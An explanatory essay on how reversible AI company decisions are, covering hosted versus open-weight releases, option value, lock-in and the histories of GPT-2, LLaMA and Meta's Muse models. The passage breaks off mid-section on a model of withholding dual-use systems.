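# Which AI company decisions can be reversed, and how to forecast when it becomes too late

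## What it means to reverse a company's decision

An AI company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but not copies of the model file that other people have already made. Google has faced both situations with its Gemma models. In 2025 US Senator Marsha Blackburn complained that Gemma had made up news stories about her, and on October 31 Google took the model off AI Studio, a website where developers try out its models, as VentureBeat reported. Google could do this without anyone's permission because it owned the site. But Google also publishes Gemma as files that anyone may download. In August 2026, *Inside the Gemmaverse* (Farabet and Lacombe, 2026) reported the billionth download. Developers had published more than 100,000 modified versions in two years, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *谷歌开源端侧模型家族 Gemma 总下载量破 10 亿次，派生超 10 万个变体* (2026). Download counts include repeats,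 so far fewer than a billion people hold a copy, but even a few hundred copies in unknown hands would make the model just as hard to recall.

The reversibility of a decision depends on how much of it can be undone, who can undo it, what undoing it would require and how long the chance lasts. These factors differ widely across the large decisions AI companies make, such as publishing models, changing their legal form, promising money to suppliers years ahead and selling shares to the public. Companies often must make these decisions before they know much about the results. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes AI systems as improving rapidly while evidence about their risks is slow to emerge. A company may well therefore learn that it chose badly only after it has committed itself.

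### The parts of an AI company

Most of what an AI company sells starts with training. Developers feed enormous amounts of text, images and other data to a neural network, a program made of many simple connected units. An algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections, called weights, when the network makes mistakes. According to Bengio and colleagues, the first stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips, further training then adapts the model to its uses, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Copying the finished weights, which are a very long list of numbers, costs almost nothing.

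A company can keep a model's weights (its parameters) private and sell hosted access, which lets customers send requests to the company's servers through an app or their own software and get answers back. Bengio and colleagues set out seven levels of access, from models that no outsider can use to models whose weights, data and code anyone can download for free. A company can move in both directions among the more closed levels. It can shut down an app, stop letting customers fine-tune a model (train it further for their own purposes) or roll out a safety fix, and the change reaches every user. Once a company publishes open weights, which anyone can download, run and modify, each user decides whether to install a fix.

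Both training and hosting need computing power. Some developers own their chips and data centers, and others rent from computing suppliers. Renters often sign a purchase commitment, a contract to pay for a minimum amount whether or not they use it. Investors supply much of the money in return for shares, and sometimes for board seats or a veto over certain decisions.

The board of directors appoints and dismisses the chief executive and approves the largest decisions. In an ordinary US company, shareholders elect the board, and directors answer to them. A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose. Anthropic is one, and OpenAI's for-profit arm became one in its 2025 restructuring. Under Delaware law, which governs many large US companies, only shareholders with a minimum stake can sue to enforce that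 balance, so members of the public cannot use the courts to hold directors to the stated purpose.

### Reversal on paper and in practice

A formal reversal withdraws or cancels a decision on paper, whether or not its effects continue. A company that deletes a model's download page has formally reversed the release. A practical reversal restores most of what the decision changed, or at least stops its further effects, as when a company switches off a hosted model for every user.

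Announced reversals are usually formal ones, which can be very quick. On November 3, 2026, the New York Times reported that students would lose access to Google Search if their schools banned Google's AI. Chris Phillips, Google's vice president for education, had explained that the two were "deeply integrated." Politicians objected the same day, and by the next afternoon Google was backing away from the policy, according to *Google Tries to Walk Back Controversial School AI Policy Following Political Backlash* (Yildirim, 2026). The retreat did not reduce schools' dependence on Google, which had given the policy its force. Students use Chromebooks, laptops that run Google's software, in about 80% of US classrooms, according to a Guardian figure cited in Bot Mutiny's *Google Gemini Schools Lawsuit* (2026).

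This kind of dependence can become lock-in, where the people who could change course won't accept the losses from doing so, even if another course would be better. A school district that runs its lessons, accounts and laptops on one company's software may keep an AI feature its teachers would rather not have, because it would have to give up too much to switch. The reversal cost is the total loss from undoing a decision, including money, customers, staff, legal exposure and harm already done. For an AI company that wants to leave a computing contract early, it might include the payments still owed and the customers the company can no longer serve.

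Three more terms describe the timing of a reversal. The correction window is the period in which a named actor can still reverse a decision with consequences that actor would accept. If a board has doubts about publishing a model's weights, the window lasts until the files go online. The upload is the closing event, a dated event after which reversal becomes much harder or impossible. For other decisions, the closing event might be a share sale or a filing deadline. Lead time is the time needed to notice a mistake, decide to correct it and carry out the correction.

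It can be too late to correct a decision even before it takes effect, if the correction's lead time is longer than the time left. Suppose a company plans to publish a model in two weeks, but its staff need three weeks to confirm a suspected danger and another week to agree on a remedy. The correction would arrive two weeks after publication. The board can still postpone the release, which takes one meeting and does not require proof that the danger is real. Postponement has what economists call option value, the gain from keeping a choice open until more is known.

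### Restoring, stopping and compensating

People who call for a company to reverse a decision may want different things. Some want the earlier state back. According to VentureBeat, users were disappointed when OpenAI removed older models from ChatGPT, and the company reinstated one of them, GPT-4o. OpenAI could do this because it still had the model's weights. If it had deleted them, it could have offered at most an apology and a similar model.

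Others mainly want the effects to stop. On December 1, 2026, parents from eight states sued Google in a federal court in Texas, asking a judge to make it remove Gemini, its main AI model, from its education products. They seek no money, Bot Mutiny reports. If they win, the order will change what happens in classrooms from then on, but it can't restore the school years pupils have already completed. The complaint accuses Google of "irreparably damaging" young people's education. That wording matters legally because US courts generally order a company to act, or to stop acting, only where money would be an inadequate remedy.

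Compensation means paying for harm that has already happened. It may be the only option when nobody can restore the earlier state or stop the effects, but it does not count as practical reversal under the definition above. A company that pays the victims of a misused model has met part of its reversal cost, but the model is still circulating.

The Blackburn episode shows how easily these aims are confused. When Google took Gemma off AI Studio, it closed one route that non-developers were using to ask the model factual questions. Developers could still use Gemma through Google's API. The removal did not correct the invented stories or compensate anyone for them. Whether Google "reversed" its decision therefore depends on what the person asking wanted. Blackburn, who said companies should shut models down until they can control them, wanted Gemma gone altogether, and the removal achieved little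 of that.

### Who can still act, and until when

A decision that one person can no longer reverse may still be reversible by someone else. For example, the managers of an AI company controlled by a charity might plan to sell that control to investors. Until anyone signs, the chief executive can drop the plan. After signing, withdrawing may breach a contract, so the board has to weigh the damages. If the law or the company's charter requires a shareholder vote, shareholders can reject the sale, but not once they have approved it. They can later try to replace the directors, but the company will still be bound by the contracts it has signed.

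The state's attorney general, its chief legal officer, oversees charities and can object or set conditions before a charity gives up its assets. This power is strongest before the sale closes, while the buyers still need the deal to go through. Afterward, the attorney general has to ask a court to undo a completed transaction. A court can block a sale outright, but only if someone with the right to sue brings a case in time. Judges are also much more willing to delay a sale than to separate two businesses that have already combined their staff and money.

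Customers cannot cancel the sale, but they can make it less profitable by leaving, as long as they have an alternative. This power often weakens gradually as they build more of their work around the product, with no specific event to mark the change.

A claim that a decision is irreversible therefore needs to specify who cannot reverse it. The same irreversibility can be a defect for one party and a benefit for another. After Gemma's removal, VentureBeat advised business customers to save their work before a provider withdraws the model it depends on, since people without a local copy of software can lose it whenever its owner decides. Google cannot take back a downloaded model, which protects customers if Google changes its mind but would also prevent Google from recalling the model if it turned out to be dangerous.

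### One-way and two-way doors

The most familiar business vocabulary for this comes from Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon. In a shareholder letter that Fortune (2016) covered that April, Bezos divided decisions into two types. Type 1 decisions, or "one-way doors," are irreversible or nearly so and call for slow deliberation and wide consultation. Type 2 decisions, or "two-way doors," can be reversed if the result is bad, so individuals or small groups with good judgment should make them quickly. The full text in Retail Week shows that Bezos worried mostly about large organizations that use the slow process for everything and so stop experimenting. A footnote, reproduced in Old School Value's *Jeff Bezos Letter Better than Warren Buffett’s?*, addresses the opposite mistake. Bezos wrote that companies that habitually make irreversible decisions lightly die before they become large, so one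 rarely sees them among big firms.

In the following year's letter, Bezos added a rule of thumb of making most decisions with about 70% of the information one would like to have. He tied this to being quick to recognize and correct bad decisions. The advice suits companies with a short lead time but is poor for a company that takes a year to notice its mistakes.

AI companies provide clear examples of both reversible and irreversible decisions. Google canceled a mobile app for AI Studio before releasing it (Sood, 2026, *Google just canceled its AI Studio mobile app*). No customer depended on the app yet, and Google could still revive the project. In contrast, *Beyond the Binary* (2026), *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), and Bengio and colleagues all treat publishing a model's weights as irreversible. Their agreement is unsurprising because the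 claim depends on how copying works and requires no forecast about AI.

Most large decisions fall somewhere between one-way and two-way doors. Andy Jassy, Bezos's successor, allowed for this in his shareholder letter for 2024, which described a two-way door as one with "few (if any) ramifications" and a one-way door as "quite difficult (if not impossible)" to go back through. Both are matters of degree, and a decision can easily have some ramifications and be fairly difficult to undo. Jassy also wrote that the vast majority of decisions are two-way doors. That is believable if one counts every choice made in a company of Amazon's size, but the few that reach a board are not a representative sample.

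Many decisions fall between fully reversible and irreversible, partly because a single decision usually has several parts. Google offered Gemma both through a web page, which it could close in a day, and as downloadable files, which it could never recover. Decisions also get harder to reverse the longer they stand. A company might remove an AI assistant from its software in the first week and get only a few complaints. Two years later, thousands of customers may rely on the assistant for their daily work, even though nobody has made any further decision about it. Even after a model's weights are published, hosting sites can take copies down. Bengio and colleagues consider this a significant barrier to many casual malicious users, though a determined one can still find the model elsewhere.

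The metaphor has a more serious weakness when applied to AI, because Bezos asked only whether the company could get back to where it was. A developer that publishes a dangerous model may return to its earlier position without much trouble by ending publication, keeping its staff and customers, and selling hosted access instead, but the people exposed to the model cannot undo their exposure. The footnote about reckless companies failing early is therefore not very reassuring here, since a company can survive a mistake that mainly harms others.

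Four kinds of decision raise these problems in different ways. Once a company publishes a model's weights, it cannot recall the copies. Restructuring a company gives new people legal rights, which they will defend. A company can often buy its way out of financial obligations to investors and suppliers, but the other side helps set the price. A company can usually withdraw AI products that have become part of its customers' work, but the customers cannot easily go back to working without them.

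## Testing how reversible a decision is and what waiting is worth

A board can assess all of these decisions with the same five steps, as long as it does so before it commits itself.

1. State the decision, and describe what a reversal would have to restore.
2. List everyone who could reverse it and what each of them would need.
3. List what other people will build, copy, sign or spend because of it.
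4. Estimate the reversal cost now, in six months and in two years.
5. Name the step that nobody can undo, and its date.

How reversible a decision looks depends on how the board describes the state it would need to restore. Suppose a company has fifteen employees who test its models for dangerous behavior before release, and management wants to close the team and pay an outside firm to do the testing. If the board describes the state to restore as "having a test team," the decision looks easy to reverse, because the company can advertise for testers at any time. A more accurate description of what the company would lose is "being able to test a new model within three weeks, using people who know our systems," which it could not restore just by advertising for testers.

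The chief executive can cancel the plan alone until the dismissal notices go out. After that, the company needs its former testers to agree to return. They will have signed contracts with other employers, the outside firm will have written test software that it owns, and product managers will have planned their releases around the firm's timetable. The board's estimates might look like this:

| | Before notices go out | Six months later | Two years later |
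|---|---|---|---|
| Money | $0.2 million | $5 million | $14 million |
| Time to restore testing | One week | Five months | Over a year |
| Whose agreement the company needs | Nobody else's | Former testers, outside firm | New recruits, outside firm |

These figures are guesses, but even a rough range shows how fast the cost rises. The irreversible step comes when the senior testers accept other jobs, probably a few weeks after the notices and well before the outside firm's first report. Knowing this, the board might keep four of the testers for six months. It would pay their salaries for longer, but it could still rebuild the team after seeing the firm's work.

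### The value of learning first

Whether an expense like that is worthwhile depends on what the company will learn in the meantime. Economists first worked this out for nature conservation. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered an area of wilderness whose future value nobody yet knows. Developing it is permanent, while preserving it leaves both choices open next year. If people will know more by then, preservation has extra value that a simple comparison of expected benefits leaves out. This quasi-option value comes entirely from being able to act on the new information, so it exists even for people who don't mind risk.

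Claude Henry published a similar result the same year in *Investment Decisions under Uncertainty* and called it the irreversibility effect. A planner who treats each uncertain payoff as if it were certain to equal its average will choose the irreversible option too often.

In an invented example, releasing a product gains 100 if it is safe (probability 0.8) and loses 600 if it is harmful (probability 0.2). If the company releases it now and can never take it back, the expected value is 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 600 = −40.

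Suppose the company instead waits one period and learns for certain whether the product is safe. The delay costs 10 in lost sales, so a safe product gains 90, and the company never releases a harmful one. Waiting is worth 0.8 × 90 = 72. Dropping the plan would be worth 0, so the company gains 72 by learning.

Now suppose the company can undo a mistake at a total cost of c instead of losing 600. Releasing immediately is then worth 80 − 0.2c, which is more than the 72 from waiting only if c is below 40. The company should therefore wait even if it could undo a mistake for 50, half of what a safe release earns.

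c must be the reversal cost on the day the company would actually reverse, which is why the procedure asks for estimates at several dates. Suppose the cost is 20 in the first week and 60 after six months. A company that needs six months to notice the harm gets 80 − 12 = 68 from releasing now, so it should wait. If better monitoring let it notice within a week, releasing now would be worth 80 − 4 = 76.

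### How large a margin to demand

Economists reached the same idea through finance. *Investment under Uncertainty* (Dixit and Pindyck, 1994) compares a chance to invest with a financial option, which is a right, but not a duty, to buy something at a set price. When a company builds a factory, Pindyck says it is "killing" the option, because it can no longer wait for news about demand and costs. A project must therefore be worth at least its cost plus the value of the option it uses up.

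That margin can be large. McDonald and Siegel (1986), in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, modeled a project whose value changes randomly over time. The best rule is to invest as soon as the value reaches a certain threshold. In the simplest version, with a fixed investment cost I, the threshold is

V* = I × β / (β − 1), where β = ½ − (r − δ)/σ² + √{[(r − δ)/σ² − ½]² + 2r/σ²}.

Here r is the interest rate, δ is the yearly return the company gives up by waiting, and σ is how much the project's value fluctuates in a year. With r and δ both at 4% and σ at 20%, β equals 2, so the company should wait until the project is worth twice its cost. McDonald and Siegel found the same threshold in simulations with reasonable parameter values. If σ doubles to 40%, the threshold rises to about 3.7 times the cost. If σ stays at 20% but δ rises to 12%, the threshold falls to about 1.2 times the cost.

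Some companies do seem to invest this way. *Testing the Option Value Theory of Irreversible Investment* compared the theory with the decisions of Canadian copper mines and found that it explained both the size and the timing of their investments. The theory is easier to apply to mines because copper has a public market price. An AI company has no comparable measure of the chance that a product is harmful, so it can rely on the formula to see what raises or lowers the threshold, but not to calculate an exact number.

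McDonald and Siegel also applied their analysis to scrapping a project. Closing a product line or dismissing a team is often irreversible too, so managers have a sound reason to wait for better news before correcting a mistake in this way, but the correction window may close while they wait.

The conservation and investment versions of option value also measure slightly different things, as *What's the Option?* (Traeger, 2013) explains. Suppose the chance of harm in the invented release is only 5%. Releasing now is worth 65, waiting without learning is worth 55.5, and waiting and learning is worth 85.5. Arrow and Fisher's measure is the value of the learning, which is 30 (85.5 − 55.5). Dixit and Pindyck's is the net gain from postponing, which is 20.5 (85.5 − 65). A board that quotes 30 as the gain from waiting has left out the 9.5 lost by delaying.

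### When waiting does not pay

Waiting has no option value if nobody will know more at the end of it. OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to environmental cost-benefit analysis, makes this point about ignorance that further information cannot resolve. In most real cases, tests reveal something but miss a lot. Suppose the company's tests catch a share d of harmful products and never flag a safe one. Waiting, then releasing whatever passes, is worth 72 − 120 × (1 − d). If the tests catch half of the harmful products, the value is 12, compared with 72 for perfect tests. If they catch less than 40%, the value is negative, and the company would do better to abandon the product than to release it after a clean result. A board that wants a postponement should ask which tests the staff will run and which results would change its mind.

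Waiting can also lose more than it gains. If delay reduces the value of a release by 10, the company should release immediately when the chance of harm is below about 1.6%. At 1%, for example, releasing now is worth 93 and waiting 89.1. *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments*, a forum post, points out that delay often reduces benefits gradually but sometimes makes people miss an opportunity completely, in which case waiting is irreversible too. Economists who study pollution face the same conflict. Emissions that stay in the environment are a reason to act early, while expensive control equipment with no other use is a reason to hold off. They have found no general rule for which reason should take priority. The results of Arrow and Fisher and of Henry are also most reliable for yes-or-no choices, and can fail when the decision is how much to do.

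Companies often argue that waiting is pointless because a rival will release anyway. If so, part of the 600 loss will happen whatever the company does, and only the extra harm from its own release should count against releasing. In the example, releasing now beats waiting only if that extra harm is below 40, so the rival would have to cause more than 560 of the 600 on its own. The argument is stronger if the rival also takes customers. If a late but safe release earned 50 instead of 90, releasing now would beat waiting as long as the extra harm was below 200. But letting the rival go first also makes waiting more valuable, because the company can learn from the rival's mistakes.

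### Why reversal costs grow

*On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983) shows how a small early lead can become almost impossible to overturn. In its model, two technologies, A and B, each become more useful as more people adopt them. Some people naturally prefer A and others B, and they arrive in random order. At first everyone picks their favorite, so A's lead over B rises or falls by one with each arrival, as if decided by a coin toss. Eventually one technology happens to get so far ahead that every new user chooses it, even those who would have preferred the other.

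Suppose that B's natural users value it at 10 more than A when neither has any users, and that each user adds 0.1 to a technology's value. These people will start choosing A when its lead passes 100 users. At a lead of 150, it would take a payment of just over 5 to get a newcomer from this group to choose B, and at a lead of 300, just over 20. Arthur concluded that small subsidies stop working after this point, while a very large one could shift the whole market to B. The cost of reversal may therefore stay near zero for a while and then rise with every new user.

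*Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) adds that people's beliefs about what others will choose can make lock-in more likely. Some companies have used the theory deliberately. "We launched Java based on Arthur's ideas," Eric Schmidt, a former chief technology officer of Sun Microsystems, says of Sun's programming language on Arthur's own web page. A company with this kind of strategy wants it to become harder for customers to reverse their choice.

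Not every market ends up this way. In Arthur's model, both technologies can survive if the benefits of extra users level off. He also cites two cotton-spinning machines that shared the market into the 1920s because mills had access to different grades of cotton.

*Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) traces the history of the QWERTY keyboard, a famous example of lock-in. At the start of the 1880s, the United States had at most about 5,000 QWERTY typewriters, and rival layouts were appearing. Late in that decade, people began learning to touch-type on QWERTY machines. Employers then bought QWERTY machines because trained typists could use them, which gave new typists a reason to learn the same layout. By the mid-1890s the industry was settling on QWERTY, and makers of other machines soon offered it as an option.

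David named three causes. The typist's skill had to match the machine, the system became cheaper to use as more people adopted it, and typists could not easily transfer their skills to another layout. Employers had little reason to pay for retraining, since a retrained typist could leave for another firm.

Meanwhile, it was getting cheaper for manufacturers to change the layout of their machines, but the cost of switching had moved to the typists. Anyone who looked only at the machines in 1895 would have wrongly concluded that the choice of keyboard was becoming easier to reverse. This is why the third step of the procedure covers what other people build and spend.

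### How often lock-in does harm

David believed that the market had settled on the wrong keyboard. He cited US Navy experiments from the 1940s in which retraining typists on August Dvorak's rival layout paid for itself within ten days. Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, replied that they could find virtually no evidence that QWERTY was inferior. Three ergonomic studies they cited found that typing was between 2.3% and 6.2% faster on Dvorak's layout.

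Later research has mostly strengthened their side on the keyboard itself. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Galbraith and Kay, 2025) reports that Dvorak conducted and wrote the Navy's 1944 study himself. A 1956 US government test with 20 typists found no justification for switching to Dvorak's layout. QWERTY also suited the first typewriters, which jammed when a typist struck neighboring metal arms one after the other. In the text of a Mark Twain book, consecutive letters fall on neighboring arms 146 times with QWERTY and 2,358 times with Dvorak's layout.

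That explains why the inventors chose QWERTY in the 1870s, but not why people still use it on keyboards with no metal arms. Galbraith and Kay argue that the alternatives offer too little improvement to justify a change. If they are right, QWERTY is a poor example of harmful lock-in, though it still shows how a choice can outlive its original purpose.

In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, Liebowitz and Margolis argue more generally that path dependence, in which earlier choices limit later ones, is often harmless. They call it inefficient only when people knew, or could have known, of a better option that was worth the cost of switching, not when a choice turned out badly for reasons nobody could have known. They argue that such inefficiency should be rare because anyone who spots the better option can make money from it. For example, the owner of a superior technology can subsidize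 its first users and recover the money from later ones.

Their main historical example is home video. Sony's Betamax had the US market almost to itself for nearly two years before RCA began selling VHS machines in 1977. Within months VHS was outselling Betamax, largely because VHS could record for longer. This shows that a head start can be overcome, at least while most households have yet to buy a machine.

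Laboratory experiments offer some support. In Hossain and Morgan's *The Quest for QWERTY* (2009), participants chose repeatedly between competing platforms. According to the researchers' summary, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Do people get stuck on QWERTY?* (2009), participants never got stuck on the inferior platform in sixty runs, even when it had a substantial head start. *Platform selection in the lab* reproduced this result, but found that coordination broke down after seemingly harmless changes to the payoffs. Participants also did worse when the inferior platform was at first the only one. We can infer little from either experiment about customers who have spent years training staff and writing software around a product, because people in a short game have nothing comparable to lose.

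Liebowitz and Margolis argue persuasively that a dominant product need not be a bad one, and David himself wrote that his story "does not establish how much of the world works this way." But their argument does little to help a board that made a reasonable choice and later finds it was wrong. They would call the choice an unforeseeable mistake rather than a market failure, and the board would still have to pay to reverse it.

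Their remedy also depends on somebody profiting from the switch. An owner can profit from moving customers to a better video recorder, but often nobody profits from withdrawing a product whose harm falls on outsiders. A board listing who could reverse a decision should therefore note who would gain by organizing the reversal, and be more pessimistic if it can't name anyone.

### Collingridge's dilemma

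A decision can become expensive to reverse before people know enough to judge it. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, people can easily change it, but they know too little about its effects to justify doing so. By the time the effects are clear, change is slow and expensive. Collingridge recommended choosing technologies whose mistakes show up quickly and cost little to correct, rather than relying on better forecasting, which he did not think would solve the problem.

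The dilemma is worst when only real use reveals the harm. In the invented release, suppose that testing inside the company cannot show whether the product is safe. Waiting is then worth nothing. But the company could release the product to a tenth of its customers for one period. If the product is harmful, the company stops and loses 60 instead of 600. If it is safe, the company gains 91, because a tenth of the customers got it without delay. The trial is worth 0.8 × 91 − 0.2 × 60 = 60.8, which is less than the 72 from waiting for a perfect test but far better than releasing to everyone or giving up. The trial works only if the company can end it and if a tenth of the customers suffer only about a tenth of the harm.

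Reversing a decision does not always get harder over time. The typewriter makers' reversal costs fell as their machines improved, and some effects fade on their own when a company stops sustaining them. So the estimates for six months and two years need reasons, such as how many customers will have joined by then and what they will have built.

### Common mistakes

People often confuse legal permission to reverse a decision with the practical ability to do it. The company in the test-team example is free to rehire its testers, but that doesn't help if they have settled into other jobs. Typists kept using QWERTY even though no law or contract required it. A contract lawyer can tell a board whether it may cancel an agreement, but the board has to ask the people who would do the work whether the company could manage afterward.

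Another mistake is to count sunk costs, meaning money that is gone whatever the company decides next. Suppose the company in the release example has already spent 300 on development. Releasing now leaves it at −340 and waiting leaves it at −228. Waiting is still better by 112, as before, so the 300 is no reason to hurry. But past spending matters when it lowers future costs. Liebowitz and Margolis note that a firm may sensibly keep using older equipment it already owns if running it costs less than buying and running something better.

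The most serious mistake is to leave out harm that happens before the reversal. Suppose the company could switch the harmful product off for 15. If the board uses that figure for c, releasing now appears to be worth 77, which is more than the 72 from waiting. But if customers suffer harm worth 90 before anyone notices the problem, c is 105 and releasing now is worth only 59. The finance department can supply the 15 from its own records, but somebody has to estimate the 90 separately because most of it will never appear in the company's accounts.

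## Publishing model weights

Publishing a model's weights is the clearest example of a decision that becomes much harder to reverse in a single day. On October 15, 2026, Meta released Muse Spark Open, a model for programming and other long tasks. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) names four sites where people could download the weights and seven companies that were already selling access to the model. Meta could have canceled the release the day before by calling a few business partners, but to reverse it a day later, it would have needed the cooperation of everyone who had downloaded the files, without knowing who they all were.

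### How published weights get out of reach

Each download is a complete copy that works without further contact with the developer. Some models are too big for most people to run. Moonshot, a Chinese company, recommends at least 64 specialized chips for its 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3, according to Commey's *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026). The smaller Muse Spark Open, with 816 billion parameters, runs on two desktop computers. But people can store a model they can't yet run and wait for cheaper hardware, so a large model is no easier to recall than a small one.

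Some people then upload the files elsewhere. Hosting sites can delete these copies, but people can also share a model through BitTorrent, where users send pieces of a file directly to each other, so the developer has no central host to ask for its removal.

Developers also make new models out of published ones by fine-tuning the weights, compressing them for smaller computers or combining them with other models. Some of these become forks, which outsiders continue to develop independently. When the Chinese company DeepSeek published its R1 model in January 2025, it also published six smaller models that it had trained on R1's answers. Two of the six were built from Meta's Llama models. Meta could have deleted every copy of Llama under its control without affecting those two.

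The license determines what people may legally do with their copies. Apache 2.0, a standard software license, gives anyone who follows its terms perpetual and irrevocable copyright permission. Meta used it for Muse Glimmer, a smaller model from August 2026 (Kitson, 2026, *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*). Meta can choose a different license for the next version, but people who already have Glimmer keep their rights, just as users of other open-source software do when its owner changes the terms.

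Meta kept more legal control over Muse Spark Open by writing its own license. According to *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* (Lambert, 2026), products must display "Built with Muse," companies with revenue above $20 million a month need a separate agreement, and all users must accept Meta's acceptable use rules. The terms also cover derived models and the model's outputs. Lambert notes that almost nobody complied with a similar display rule for Llama, and expects Meta to pursue only egregious violations. To pursue one, Meta would have to find the violator and sue in a country whose courts would help.

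Users don't have to install fixes, so people who want a model for something harmful can keep the faulty version or fine-tune it until it stops refusing their requests. Meta gave Muse Spark Open additional safety training because others would run it without the filters a hosting company can add. As Bengio and colleagues point out, people can use published models where nobody is monitoring them, so the developer may never hear about the misuse that would have prompted a fix.

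### What the company can still change

After the upload, the company still controls its own later actions.

| | What the company can do | Who can ignore it |
|---|---|---|
| Later releases | Keep the next model private | Anyone satisfied with the current one |
| Later licenses | Put stricter terms on the next version | Anyone who keeps the old version |
| Hosting | Close its own download page and ask other sites to remove copies | Anyone with a private copy |
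| Documentation | Publish warnings, known faults and advice on safe use | Anyone who doesn't read it |
| Support | Stop helping users of the old model, or help them move to a safer one | Anyone who maintains a copy alone |

These measures work best on the users the company is least worried about. A bank that uses a published model will probably read a safety warning and move to a supported version because it answers to customers and regulators, but a criminal group has no such reason to switch. The measures may therefore achieve most of a practical reversal if the company wants to protect ordinary users from a fault, but they can do much less about deliberate misuse.

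### How OpenAI and Meta changed course

OpenAI published GPT-2, a model that could write fluent passages of text, in stages. When it announced the model in February 2019, it published only the smallest of four versions because it feared that people would use the largest to mass-produce spam and fake news. It published larger versions in May and August, and the largest on November 5, 264 days after the announcement. Each stage was irreversible, but until November OpenAI could still have kept the largest version private. When it published that version, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then, two recent graduates of Brown University had trained and published their own version of the full-size model, so waiting longer would have protected little.

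OpenAI then stopped publishing its language models. In 2020 it offered GPT-3 only as a hosted service, and in March 2023 its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, called the earlier openness "wrong" (Fortune, 2023). In August 2025 OpenAI partly reversed this policy by publishing two gpt-oss models under Apache 2.0, while keeping its strongest models private. People could still download GPT-2 throughout these policy changes.

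Meta lost control of the weights of its first LLaMA model without deciding to publish them. On February 24, 2023, it announced that researchers could apply for access to the weights for noncommercial use. About a week later, someone posted a BitTorrent link to them on the message board 4chan. Meta sent takedown notices to GitHub and Hugging Face, two sites where people were sharing the files or tools for downloading them. Some pages disappeared, but the BitTorrent copies kept circulating.

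On March 13, researchers at Stanford University presented Alpaca, a version of the smallest LLaMA that they had spent less than $600 fine-tuning to follow instructions. They soon took their public demo offline, but their code and training data stayed available, and other people reproduced the model. Meta had planned a limited release that it could end by refusing further applications. It became too late to reverse the release when the files reached the first person willing to pass them on, and Meta had no way of knowing when that happened.

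Meta deliberately published the weights of its next model, Llama 2, on July 18, 2023, and most companies could use it commercially. A year later Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote that open source was "necessary for a positive AI future," but by 2025 he had begun to express reservations (Fortune, 2025). In spring 2026 the company released Muse Spark as a closed model, which *Life After Llama* described as a pivot away from Meta's open-weights strategy.

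On August 10, 2026, Zuckerberg announced that Meta would "resume releasing some open source models soon" (Fox Business, *Zuckerberg lays out vision to put superintelligent AI in everyone's hands*), and Meta published Muse Glimmer the same day. In September it released Muse Spark 1.3 but would not say whether it would publish the weights, according to Constantin's *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). On October 12 it began offering its most capable models through its own service (Meta, *Muse Wonder*, 2026). Three days later it released Muse Spark Open, which PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) identifies as an earlier model than Muse Spark 1.3.

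Meta now publishes smaller and older models and keeps its best ones private. Kitson reports that Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, attributes this to security and performance. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) had already described a similar plan to publish some models and keep others private in April, so the August announcement was less of a change in policy than it appeared.

The history of both companies suggests that a company can stop publishing weights, though it cannot take back those it has already released. How much stopping achieves depends on what the company wants to undo. Old models lose most of their users as better ones appear, and by April 2026 Meta's Llama 4 had fallen well behind its rivals. A company that stops publishing so that customers will pay for its latest model can therefore achieve most of its aim within a year or two. But if a published model can guide a beginner through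 making a biological weapon, the arrival of better models does not make it less dangerous.

A company that goes back to publishing weights may also have trouble regaining developers. Excluding Muse Spark Open and Beam, a model from the US company Reflection, Lambert counts more than 20 Chinese open models better than the best Western one. Developers who built on those Chinese models during Meta's absence now have a reason to stay with them. Lambert also finds that Western open models attract far more users than Chinese models of similar size and performance, so Meta may win many developers back, but it is too early to tell.

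### If a rival will publish anyway

Irreversibility matters less if somebody else will soon publish an equally capable model. Suppose a published model would cause 10 units of harm a month for five years, or 600 in total. If a rival would publish an equivalent after five months, the company's release adds only 50 units, even though it still can't be undone. A 30% chance that the rival never publishes raises the expected extra harm to 0.7 × 50 + 0.3 × 600 = 215 units.

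The lag between closed models and comparable open ones has been shrinking. *Beyond the Binary* cites a 2024 estimate by the research group Epoch AI of 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues put the lag at less than a year. The latest measurement is from July 2026, when the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported that leading open models did about as well on cybersecurity tests as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Its tests between January and September 2025 had shown a lag of six to ten months.

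These figures cover one field, and Commey notes that the evidence on longer tasks comes from only a handful of simulated networks. But *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) also found in October that the overall gap was still narrow and that closed models were not visibly pulling away. Open models can also be far cheaper. At advertised prices, the institute estimated that one long simulated attack would cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro.

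A company deciding whether to publish the weights of an unreleased model should expect a longer wait than the measured lag, which starts when a closed model goes on sale. Developers have their models for some time before that, and never sell some of them. The lag also depends on the decisions that people use it to justify. If Meta publishes because Moonshot will, and Moonshot publishes because Meta will, each can cite a short lag that would be longer if the other held back.

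### Who gains time when a model stays private

Commey turns the argument about rivals into a mathematical model. A laboratory has an AI model that people can use both to attack computer systems and to defend them. It can

- keep the model on its own servers or limit access to approved users,
- give it to selected defenders first and publish it later,
- publish it immediately with safeguards, or
- publish it immediately with few restrictions.

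Commey considers three groups of users. If the laboratory withholds its model, sophisticated adversaries, such as states and organized criminals, might steal the weights, use a rival's model or train their own. Defenders, such as small organizations and volunteers who maintain software, usually have fewer alternatives. Opportunistic attackers act only if access is easy.

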